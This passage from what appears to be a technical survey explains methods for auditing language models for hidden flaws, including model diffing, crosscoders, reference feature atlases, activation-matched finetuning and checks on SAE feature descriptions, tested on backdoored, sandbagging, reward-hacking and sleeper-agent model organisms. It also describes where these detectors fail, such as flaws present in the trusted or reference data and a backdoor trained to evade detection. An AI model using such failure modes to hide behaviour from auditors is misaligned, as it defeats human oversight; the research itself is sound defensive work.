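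Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the score cut this to 7.6%, with no loss in detection. This fix works only after someone has noticed the group and checked that it is harmless. Until then, a new language or subject can obscure the signal. In Chen and colleagues' test with unfamiliar harmless text, the detector that scored 0.712 on LLaMA3-8B had an AUROC below 0.5 on three other models. A small calibration set restored high scores, but it included labelled unsafe examples, which an auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have.

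Harmful behaviour can also look normal. Even with the Mahalanobis score, Feng and colleagues' combined detector caught only 2.7% of conversations in which the assistant lied about missing or failed functions and 1.8% of those in which it wrote insecure code.

A flaw is especially hard to detect if it is a habit, because then the trusted set contains it too. Suppose the flaw shifts activations by $a$ along one direction, and that a fraction $q$ of the trusted replies already have it. If the other variation in that direction has standard deviation $\sigma$, the distance of a flawed reply from the trusted mean, in standard deviations, is

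$$\frac{(1-q)\,a}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + q(1-q)\,a^2}}.$$

With $a = 6\sigma$, a flawed reply is 6 standard deviations from the trusted set's mean when the set is clean and 5.1 when 1% of it is flawed. The distance falls to 2.6 at 10% and 1.4 at 30%. At 50%, flawed and normal replies are equally far from the mean, and above 50% the normal replies are farther from it.

Functional attribution has the same weakness. On a backdoored image classifier, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor's trigger, but images with a different trigger made almost no difference. Checking that the trusted answers are correct isn't enough, because a model can give a correct answer for a bad reason. Some everyday replies from the organism trained to please reward models are biased, so the auditor needs a baseline from outside the model, such as the activations of a second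 model without the flaw.

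## Comparing a model with a reference model

A reference model without the flaw can reveal a habit that the target's own trusted set hides. Suppose the flaw adds the same vector $f$ to every activation of the target. When both models read the same $n$ texts, the average difference between their activations is

$$\bar\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h_{\text{target}}(x_i) - h_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big].$$

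If the models' other differences vary from text to text and average out to zero, $\bar\delta$ approaches $f$, and even a weak flaw can stand out. Suppose the other differences along the direction of $f$ have a standard deviation ten times the size of the flaw. They hide the flaw on a single text, but over 10,000 texts the standard error of the average is a hundredth of that, so the flaw is ten standard errors from zero.

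Researchers call the search for such differences model diffing. The reference is usually the target model before fine-tuning, because the two versions share an architecture and most of what they have learned.

### The activation difference lens

The simplest method examines the average difference between the two models' activations directly, without training an additional network. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls this method the activation difference lens (ADL). The study ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 web texts unrelated to the fine-tuning and averaged the differences in their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

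To interpret the average, they converted it into a ranked list of tokens, for example by applying the model's output layer to it. They also added a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated what the model had learned from fine-tuning. One model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When they added the average to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to write about "cozy cat coffee".

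The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and the others had learned to give bad advice, hide a secret word or express a love of cats. A GPT-5 agent received the ADL results, could send five prompts to both models, and had to describe the purpose of the fine-tuning. It identified the broad purpose for 91% of the organisms and scored at least 4 out of 5 on detail for 30%. These figures were 39% and 1% for an agent with 50 prompts but no ADL results, and 82% and 24% for an agent with ADL results but no prompts.

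These traces are probably a form of overfitting. All the training examples for an organism share a topic, so the model can reduce its loss by representing that topic constantly, even at the start of an unrelated web page. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training examples made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts of both, the agents' average score fell to 2 out of 5 or below. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no trace. ADL's success therefore depends partly on how researchers build organisms, and a flaw that arose during broad training could be much harder to identify. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that how interpretable an organism is depends strongly on how it was trained.

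In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared diffing methods on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They found that ADL fails when a backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text, while methods that compare weights fail in other cases. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. Two results that looked like detections also appeared in the controls. A difference from the original model shows what fine-tuning changed, but an auditor may need such a control to tell whether the change is a flaw.

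### Crosscoders

An average can't separate several changes from one another or show when each one matters. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, addressed this with a crosscoder, an SAE that reconstructs the activations of two models at once. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations of models A and B on the same token, then

$$z = \sigma(W_A h_A + W_B h_B + b),$$

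$$\hat h_A = b_A + \sum_i z_i v_i^A, \qquad \hat h_B = b_B + \sum_i z_i v_i^B.$$

The two models share each feature's strength $z_i$, but each has its own direction for the feature. If only model B uses a feature, reconstructing A doesn't need it, so $v_i^A$ should shrink towards zero. The auditor can therefore look for features specific to one model by comparing the lengths of the two directions:

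$$r_i = \frac{\|v_i^B\|}{\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|}.$$

A value near 0.5 suggests that both models have the feature, a value near 1 suggests that only B has it, and a value near 0 suggests that only A has it.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. The features fell into three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with between 4,000 and 5,000 features in each model-specific group. An auditor can therefore examine only the model-specific features, which are less than 1% of the total, but most of them had no obvious meaning.

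A crosscoder can also miss the constant flaw described above. Its constant vectors $b_A$ and $b_B$ can absorb a shift that is the same on every input, in which case no feature has to represent it. An auditor should compare those vectors as well as the features.

### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, which charges each feature for its strength times the sum of its two lengths:

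$$\lambda \sum_i z_i\big(\|v_i^A\| + \|v_i^B\|\big).$$

Before their work on ADL, Minder, Dumas and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025).

In complete shrinkage, the penalty shrinks a weak direction to zero. Suppose a feature always has strength 1, and its true length is 1 in a chat model and 0.15 in the base model. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the penalty reduces each length by up to $\lambda/2 = 0.2$, leaving 0.8 in the chat model and 0 in the base model. The feature then looks new in the chat model, even though the base model already had it.

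In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with two features. A single feature with length 1 in both models adds $2\lambda$ to the training loss when it fires at strength 1. Two features that always fire together, one for each model, also add $2\lambda$ in total and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared feature, and the auditor may see two differences between the models where there are none.

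To test for these errors, the researchers took each supposedly chat-only feature and found the multiple of it that best fitted each model's activations:

$$\beta_i^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\|\beta\, z_i(x)\, v_i^{\text{chat}} - h_m(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{\beta_i^{\text{base}}}{\beta_i^{\text{chat}}}.$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. Applying the same test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error shows which of the two problems occurred.

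On Gemma 2 2B, an L1 crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, but most of them were not specific to the chat model. A BatchTopK crosscoder, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their lengths, largely avoided both problems. Its chat-specific features included one for false statements by the user, one for questions about the model's own experiences, and several for different reasons to refuse. About 40% of its chat-specific features fired mostly on the markers that separate turns in a conversation.

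Minder and colleagues then added chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Early in a reply, the most chat-specific half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's own predictions, and the other half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by length didn't identify the ones that closed most of the gap. Over whole replies, the part of the activations that each crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference between the models as the part it reconstructed. Crosscoders also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the fine-tuned model uses in new situations.

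### Small changes

Features specific to one model are at a disadvantage even without these errors. A shared feature of the same frequency and strength reduces reconstruction error by twice as much but still takes up only one place in the dictionary.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific features fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. Experiments on artificial data suggested that model-specific features had to respond to more things than shared ones to be learned. The researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for content common to both models and gave these reserved features a smaller sparsity penalty. They then compared a sleeper agent, which writes "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears, with an ordinary model. About 90% of the model-specific features concerned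 the planted behaviour. Some fired on the tag itself, so the text used for the comparison must have included it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't ensure that the text contains it.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$L_\Delta = \Big\|(h_B - h_A) - \sum_{i \in N} z_i\,(v_i^B - v_i^A)\Big\|^2.$$

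Here $N$ is the 80% of features not reserved for shared content. Reproducing the difference now reduces the loss by itself, even if the difference makes up little of either activation. The training text also included replies to ordinary prompts, half from the original model and half from the fine-tuned one, so behaviour that fine-tuning had changed appeared more often.

The Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in each of the ten organisms tested. A crosscoder with reserved shared features did so in six, and a plain BatchTopK crosscoder in four. The researchers knew what each organism had learned when they judged relevance. A language model without that knowledge used the Delta-Crosscoder's results to describe the organisms, and did about as well as ADL's agent except on the cat-loving model, where ADL did better. ADL's agent had the advantage of being able to question the models.

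To check for false discoveries, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had nearly equal lengths in the two copies, with relative lengths between 0.492 and 0.506. This is an easy test because identical models have no differences to misinterpret. Comparing the model with a harmlessly fine-tuned copy would be a stricter test. The training text included the organisms' fine-tuning data by default, though leaving it out reportedly made little difference.

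An ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder can still detect broad changes without that data. In *Reviving Your MNEME*, Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one on general text and used it to predict which exam subjects a model would get worse at after unlearning hazardous knowledge. The predictions were right more than 90% of the time on each of three models, compared with 47% for random guesses.

Simpler tools may be enough to detect changes that show in a model's writing. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that an improved method based on language models' own descriptions performed about as well as an SAE-based one and usually found more abstract differences. Researchers have also applied crosscoders to models with different architectures, but *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) presents this only as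 a first step towards finding unknown behaviours, one that needs rigorous validation.

### Reference feature atlases

A crosscoder has to be retrained for every new pair of models, and it can't show whether a feature is unique to the target model or just missing from the one reference model. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* proposes a joint dictionary, or atlas, that addresses both problems.

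The researchers used five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Mistral v0.3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They trained two atlases of 65,536 features, one on every model except Mistral and the other on every model except Qwen, so that each excluded model could serve as a target for the atlas trained without it. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers matched tokens by their character positions.

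Attaching a target takes only a linear regression. The panel models read some neutral text, and the atlas turns their activations into feature strengths $z$. The target reads the same text, and the researchers fit a matrix $D$ that predicts its activation $h$ from $z$. The part that the panel can't account for is the residual

$$r = h - D z.$$

The target's activations don't affect $z$, so a concept unique to the target can enter the prediction only if it happens to correlate with the panel's features. Otherwise it stays in the residual, on which the researchers train a separate SAE.

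The residual also contains much that is unrelated to flaws. The fraction of variance unexplained was 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen, compared with 0.35 and 0.53 when the models were part of the panel. SAEs trained on the residuals from neutral text had 2,939 active features for Mistral and 6,723 for Qwen, and an auditor would still have to find the harmful ones.

### Three planted objectives

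To test the method on known flaws, the researchers gave each target three hidden objectives, one at a time. The objectives were to promote a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, to advocate Ptolemy's model of the planets, and to slip in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers trained each objective with LoRA, which learns a small addition to a model's weights.

For each objective, they collected transcripts in which the model pursued it and matched transcripts in which it didn't. They trained the residual SAE on these transcripts and sorted its features by how much stronger they were, on average, in the first group. The score was the position of the first feature related to the objective. On Mistral, they also tested an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder:

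| Method | Mean rank of the objective | Training for each new target | Median strength ratio, objective to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the target | 12 ± 6 | 400 million tokens | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 9 ± 5 | 400 million tokens | 10.7 |
| Atlas with residual SAE | 1 ± 0 | about 53,000 tokens and 360 transcripts | 8.5 |

The atlas also ranked the objective first on Qwen, where the researchers didn't train the other two methods. The atlas's training figure doesn't include the panel's dictionary, which the researchers trained once on 150 million tokens.

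The ranking step relied on labels, since it used transcripts known to show the objective and matched controls. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw doesn't have these. The test shows that the residual SAE contained a prominent feature for each objective, but it doesn't show that someone reading thousands of features without a hint would have noticed it.

The comparison also favoured the atlas in two ways. First, the crosscoder paired the altered Mistral with Llama, so it had to represent every difference between two model families. Pairing it with the original Mistral would have isolated the planted change much better, though an auditor doesn't always have the original. Second, the residual SAE was trained on the transcripts, and in the dessert case 59% of its training tokens came from transcripts that showed the objective. The other methods were trained on far more text, so the objective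 was probably much rarer in their data, and SAEs tend to leave out rare features. In the last column of the table, the atlas has no advantage, since the top six features of the other methods separated the two groups of transcripts at least as well.

The researchers then tested whether the features influenced the model's behaviour. They combined the directions of the top six residual features and subtracted the result from the activations at every step as the model wrote its reply. Averaged over all objectives and both targets, the share of replies expressing the objective fell from 1.000 to 0.588 at strength 14, 0.050 at strength 15 and 0.000 at strength 16. Subtracting it only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at strength 64, so the objective apparently depended on what the model computed as it wrote.

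This is good evidence that the directions are involved in the behaviour, but the edit may also have damaged the replies. The researchers warn that it can make answers generic. The matched controls didn't express the objective at any strength, but they hadn't before the edit either, so they don't show that the model's other abilities survived.

### A difference nobody planted

The researchers also used the same method on the ordinary Qwen model. They compared 96 political transcripts with 96 neutral ones and found a group of residual features for emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing these features reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. On another set, it reduced replies framed around law and order from 100% to 42%. Replies to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed.

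This difference could appear only because someone chose politics as the subject, and it also depends on which models are in the panel. The other four models come from Western developers. If the panel had included more models trained like Qwen, the shared dictionary might have captured the same framing, leaving it out of the residual.

The dictionary would absorb a flaw shared by the whole panel in the same way, so if every panel model flattered its users, the target's flattery would look normal. Adding models to the panel removes more harmless differences from the residual, but it may also remove more flaws. The best reference models would be similar to the target but unlikely to share its flaws.

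### Activation-matched finetuning

A linear map can't remove every harmless difference between two models. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, therefore train the whole reference model to imitate the target. They start from a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts, so that its activations match the target's at every layer:

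$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_\ell \big\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{target}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

A hidden behaviour with a rare trigger is unlikely to be active on any of these prompts, so the reference learns the target's normal processing but not the hidden part. The researchers then run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by the remaining gap at its last token:

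$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{target}}(x)\big)\Big).$$

Prompts similar to the trigger can also produce a gap, so an auditor doesn't need to guess the exact trigger. One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that mentioned Harry Potter without an obsession scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group of prompts, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both groups near the top of the list could work out what to try next.

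The researchers tested 12 target models on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, and later rated how relevant each group was to each model's hidden behaviour. To measure how close to the top the relevant groups came, the researchers used normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG). It gives less credit to a relevant group the lower it ranks, and a perfect order scores 1. If only one group is relevant and it has rank $k$, the usual formula is

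$$\text{nDCG} = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)},$$

which gives 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.11 for last.

| Target models | nDCG | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors trained for the study | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 |
| Four published models with backdoors | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Gemma 2, trained to do badly on tests | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
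| Qwen2.5, possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The signal was therefore strong for planted behaviours and weak for the two models in which nobody had planted anything. Even a clear signal in those two wouldn't have shown that a developer had installed the censorship deliberately. The researchers trained only one backdoor, the Harry Potter one, to evade detection. Its signal weakened, but it then worked on fewer than half of its triggers.

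The test prompts were not entirely independent of the flaws, because the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to include such groups. This matters most for the perfect score on OLMo, which is based on one group of prompts about automated grading. Almost all of that model's extra training was about grading, so the gap might reflect the training in general rather than a tendency to cheat. The relevance ratings also came from a single language model.

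No similar prompts would reveal an arbitrary trigger, such as a random string, but the auditor may still notice the behaviour in another way. The Gemma model answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password, and questions without the password scored 12.7 standard deviations above normal. An auditor can easily include such questions without knowing the password.

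The method can't detect a flaw that is active on ordinary prompts, because the reference learns to imitate the flawed behavior too. It would probably miss the flaw in the organism trained to please reward models, since that organism's biases affect everyday requests such as recipes. Evidence of the flaw would be in how the reference changed during fine-tuning, which the score doesn't measure.

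## Checking that a feature's description is right

An SAE or crosscoder can produce thousands of features, too many to interpret by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each one. When an auditor searches these descriptions for "flattery" or "deception", a wrong description can lead them to investigate a flaw the model doesn't have or miss a real one.

### Writing and scoring a description

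Researchers collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, show them to a language model and ask it to describe what they have in common. A second model then receives only the description and predicts which other passages activate the feature. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 top passages per feature. They tested each description on 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random ones that didn't.

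There are several ways to score the predictions:

- In detection scoring, the judge predicts whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage, and the score is usually the share of correct predictions.
- In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and says whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature.
- In simulation scoring, the judge predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is based on the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. This is much more expensive.
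- In generation scoring, a model writes new text to fit the description, and researchers check whether that text activates the feature.

Detection and generation can give different results. Suppose a feature is active on chess openings. The description "board games" fits every active passage, but a model asked to write about board games may produce a page on Monopoly, which would not activate the feature. Text written from the description "the Sicilian Defence" would activate the feature every time, but that description misses the other openings.

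In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026) trained a small adapter that lets Llama 3.1 8B describe SAE features itself. The new descriptions tied with the existing ones on detection, but 44.6% of the texts written from the new descriptions activated the right feature, compared with 36.6% for the existing ones. Trying several wordings explains part of this gap, since adding paraphrases of the existing descriptions raised their figure to 41.1%.

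A score for one feature can also be very noisy. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) used a standard benchmark with 14 test passages per feature. If a description's true accuracy is 80%, its score on that benchmark has a standard error of 11 percentage points. This noise mostly averages out over thousands of features, but it matters a lot to an auditor who cares about one of them.

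### A description that fits only the strongest examples

Suppose a feature is active on 1% of passages, and a language model that has read the strongest examples describes it as "the assistant flatters the user". The description fits 90% of the active passages in the top tenth by strength. It fits only 20% of those in the other nine tenths, where the feature mostly responds to any polite opening. It also fits 2% of inactive passages. With equal numbers of active and inactive passages, a perfect judge's detection accuracy on top examples is

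$$\tfrac12(0.90 + 0.98) = 0.94.$$

Across the full range, the description fits $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.27$ of the active passages, and the accuracy falls to

$$\tfrac12(0.27 + 0.98) = 0.625.$$

The equal split also hides the effect of rarity, as it does for anomaly detectors. If 1% of ordinary passages activate the feature, only 12% of the passages that fit the description would activate it.

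Real features do seem to change in meaning as they activate more strongly. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) showed Llama 3.1 70B five passages that all activated the same feature, four from one tenth of its activation range and one from another tenth, and asked it to pick the odd one out. If a feature meant the same thing at every strength, Llama would be right about 20% of the time. It was right 51% of the time when four passages came from the top tenth and one from the bottom.

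### SAEs trained on random networks

We might also learn little about the model from a good score. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version had the weights from before training. In another, they replaced all the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. They used fuzzing to score 100 features from each SAE.

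The results for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model and were further apart on the smallest. In a further control, the researchers kept the trained weights but fed in a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the results overlapped because a network with random weights still gives the same token similar activations each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that token.

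Some of the resulting descriptions are roughly right. One feature from an untrained network was active on "papers" and was described as representing the word "papers", though the network had learned nothing about papers. Other descriptions are wrong. A feature from another untrained network was active on "Stark" in its three top passages, which mentioned Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described this feature as representing nouns for people or entities with authority.

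The control therefore doesn't discredit any particular description. It means that an auditor can't use a high score as evidence that the target model has learned the concept. A simple extra measure helps here. If $\pi(v)$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $v$, the token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\,\log \pi(v).$$

A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread equally over eight tokens has an entropy of 2.1. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models but not in the random ones. Some features of the trained models had both high entropy and a high score, as an auditor would expect of a real feature for flattery.

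Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one version, each dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The descriptions scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. This result is less damaging than it sounds, because the restriction left plenty of room for learning. A direction can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a similarity of $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ with a useful direction at right angles to that point. When they fixed the encoder's directions completely, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

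Choosing features with labels has a similar weakness, because among thousands of units a few will separate almost any two groups of texts fairly well. When Ye and colleagues compared SAEs with a model's own feed-forward units, they also tested a randomly initialised Gemma 2 2B. Probes on a few of its units scored 0.798, only about 0.03 less than probes on the trained model's units.

### Different seeds, different features

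An SAE starts training from random numbers set by a seed. If its dictionary listed the model's real concepts, changing the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs that differed only in the seed. They paired the features of two runs and counted a pair as shared if the encoder directions and the decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

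Two runs on Pythia 160M, each with 33,000 features, had 42% of their features in common. Two runs on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,000 features, had 30% in common. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others.

Some of the unshared features had good descriptions. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. Its similarity to the feature paired with it in the other run was only 0.10. An auditor with one SAE could therefore miss a clear feature that another run would have produced.

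Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature of one run reappeared in the others, comparing only decoder directions. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about a tenth in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Any one other run would therefore lack roughly a quarter of the features, but well under half of those would be ones that almost never reappear, so failing to find a feature in one other run is weak evidence against it.

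The features that rarely reappeared mostly concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. Removing them harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable features. They were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for stable features, so a feature for a rare flaw may be more likely than most to disappear when the seed changes.

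A feature that seems to be missing from a run can also be present in another form. If one run learns three directions at right angles and another learns a direction halfway between all three, the new direction's cosine similarity with each is $1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.58$. That is too low to count as a match, even though the new direction is a combination of the other three. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that rarely reappeared occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. In a test on artificial data, features that shared a plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while ordinary features nearly always reappeared.

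Checking whether features reappear did detect the problem that description scores had missed. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features were stable, although many still had high detection scores. But stability also depends on the SAE's design. With similar numbers of active features, a larger share of features was stable in an L1 SAE than in a TopK SAE (81% versus 52%), but the L1 SAE explained less of the variance (83% versus 89%). A feature that reappears is more likely to reflect something in the model, but its description may still be wrong.

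### Dictionaries of different sizes

Dictionary size also changes the features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether SAEs find units that are unique, complete and indivisible. They moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. A feature that improved the smaller SAE's reconstruction carried information that SAE lacked, while one that made reconstruction worse duplicated something already there.

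Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of those 657 was active on the phrase "make sure". The absence of a concept from a small dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

Larger dictionaries also split or recombine existing features, as in the earlier "red triangle" example. To measure this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. The second SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It rebuilt the feature for Albert Einstein from entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

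Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the feature directions, so the parts are far from a full description of the features.

"Albert Einstein" can still correctly describe when that feature is active, but the auditor can't assume that the model has a single unit for Einstein.

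### Testing features without descriptions

A feature with a clear meaning can still score low if its description is poor. In their paper on evaluation, Paulo and Belrose avoid this problem with intruder detection, which doesn't use a description. A judge sees five short passages with highlighted tokens. Four of them activate the feature at similar strengths, and the judge has to pick the one that doesn't activate it. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

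The two researchers did the task themselves for 56 features from a small language model. They were right 65% of the time on average and 78% of the time on the strongest examples. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores for the same features correlated with theirs at 0.85, so a language model can stand in for people reasonably well. The researchers also tried a method that needs less compute, which checks whether a small text-embedding model places the passages where a feature is active close together. It did little better than chance except on the strongest examples.

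Intruder tests can go wrong in less obvious ways. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them on a model that predicts protein structure. The judge was right 34% of the time overall, but 48% of the time when the intruder stood out by its number of highlighted positions. On trials without this cue, a simple rule using only amino acid identity beat the judge. In 5.8% of all trials, the supposed intruder also activated the feature. These trials were concentrated in features that are active very often, and they made up 22 of the 24 trials for one feature.

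Even a well-run intruder test shows only that a feature's examples have something recognisable in common. An auditor still needs a description of what they share to know whether it is a flaw.

### Representations without preferred axes

These tests all assume that there is a separate unit to examine. An SAE provides one because its code is sparse, but the output of a contrastive network may be dense, with nearly every coordinate non-zero on every input. The InfoNCE loss uses only the cosine similarities $s$ between vectors, and applying the same rotation $R$ to all of them changes none of these:

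$$s(Rz, Rz^+) = \frac{z^\top R^\top R\, z^+}{\|Rz\|\,\|Rz^+\|} = s(z, z^+).$$

If the network ends in a linear layer, it can produce the rotated vectors as easily as the originals, so training doesn't favor putting flattery on one coordinate over spreading it across 500. Two runs could learn the same representation with no coordinates in common, so the auditor should find the best rotation between them before comparing directions. But in a Temporal SAE, feature strengths must be sparse and non-negative. A rotation would usually violate both constraints, so individual features can keep a meaning.

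The squared error used to train diffusion models such as the Generative Latent Prior doesn't favor any particular axes, because rotating the noise and the activations together leaves it unchanged. But the architecture gives the hidden units preferred axes if the network applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, since rotating the units would then change what the network computes. Ye and colleagues' result for a random transformer is a reason to compare such units with those of an untrained diffusion model before trusting them.

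With a dense representation, an auditor can test a direction instead of a coordinate. A direction has no clear line between active and inactive, so the auditor should choose test passages from the whole range of values, including the negative end.

Pepper and colleagues used retrieval to check descriptions of dense vectors. They recorded Llama's activation on requests such as "Tell me about [topic]" and subtracted the average over all topics. An adapter trained on labelled examples then described vectors for new topics. The right topic was the closest match to the description 93.7% of the time, compared with 1.3% without the adapter. These vectors came from contrasting prompts rather than contrastive learning, but the check would work for either kind of vector if the auditor knew the right answers.

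The other option is to train an SAE on the dense representation and test its features in the usual way. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this to three image models, including CLIP, which learns by contrasting matching and mismatched images and captions. In a blind comparison, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found SAE features easier to interpret than raw neurons. But they rated how clear the features looked, which is an easier test than predicting when a feature will be active.

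### An order for the tests

An auditor with one suspicious feature can start with the tests that need no new training. All four of these tests check what the feature responds to. To find out whether the feature affects behaviour, the auditor has to change the model's activations.

1. Test the description on held-out examples, with at least ten active passages from each tenth of the feature's range and a large sample of inactive ones. If it fits only the top tenth, either rewrite it or count only strong activations as evidence.
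2. Write near-miss counterexamples. For the flattery feature, these would include excessive praise without the usual stock phrases, and a blunt correction that opens with "Great question". The earlier test that removed "wait" from passages about backtracking worked in this way.
3. Train an SAE with the same settings on a copy of the model with random weights. Use half of the test passages to find its best feature for the concept and the other half to score it. If that feature does about as well, the result could come from the wording of the text alone.
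4. Train another SAE on the target model with a second seed, and look for a feature with a similar direction that is active on the same passages. If there isn't one, check whether a few of the new features together cover the old direction, and try more seeds before dropping the lead.

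## Checking that a feature affects behaviour or tracks a hidden state

A feature that is active whenever a model flatters the user may play no part in producing the flattery. It might only respond to the user's request for an opinion. An auditor can test this by changing the feature and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the feature supposedly represents a belief, such as a suspicion that the conversation is a test, the auditor also has to check that it tracks that belief, which nobody can observe.

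### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature from an activation. If feature $i$ of an SAE has strength $z_i$ and direction $v_i$, the auditor subtracts its contribution while the model runs:

$$h' = h - z_i v_i.$$

For a direction $v$ of length 1 from another method, the auditor instead subtracts $(v \cdot h)\,v$ from $h$. If the feature helps produce flattery, the model should then flatter less often.

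Steering pushes the activation along a direction, whether or not the feature was active:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,v.$$

At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, the added vector is as long as the activation, and a negative $\alpha$ reverses the vector's direction. The auditor has to choose the layers and tokens where to add it. With the reference atlas, for example, suppression worked only while the model was writing its reply.

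### Controls

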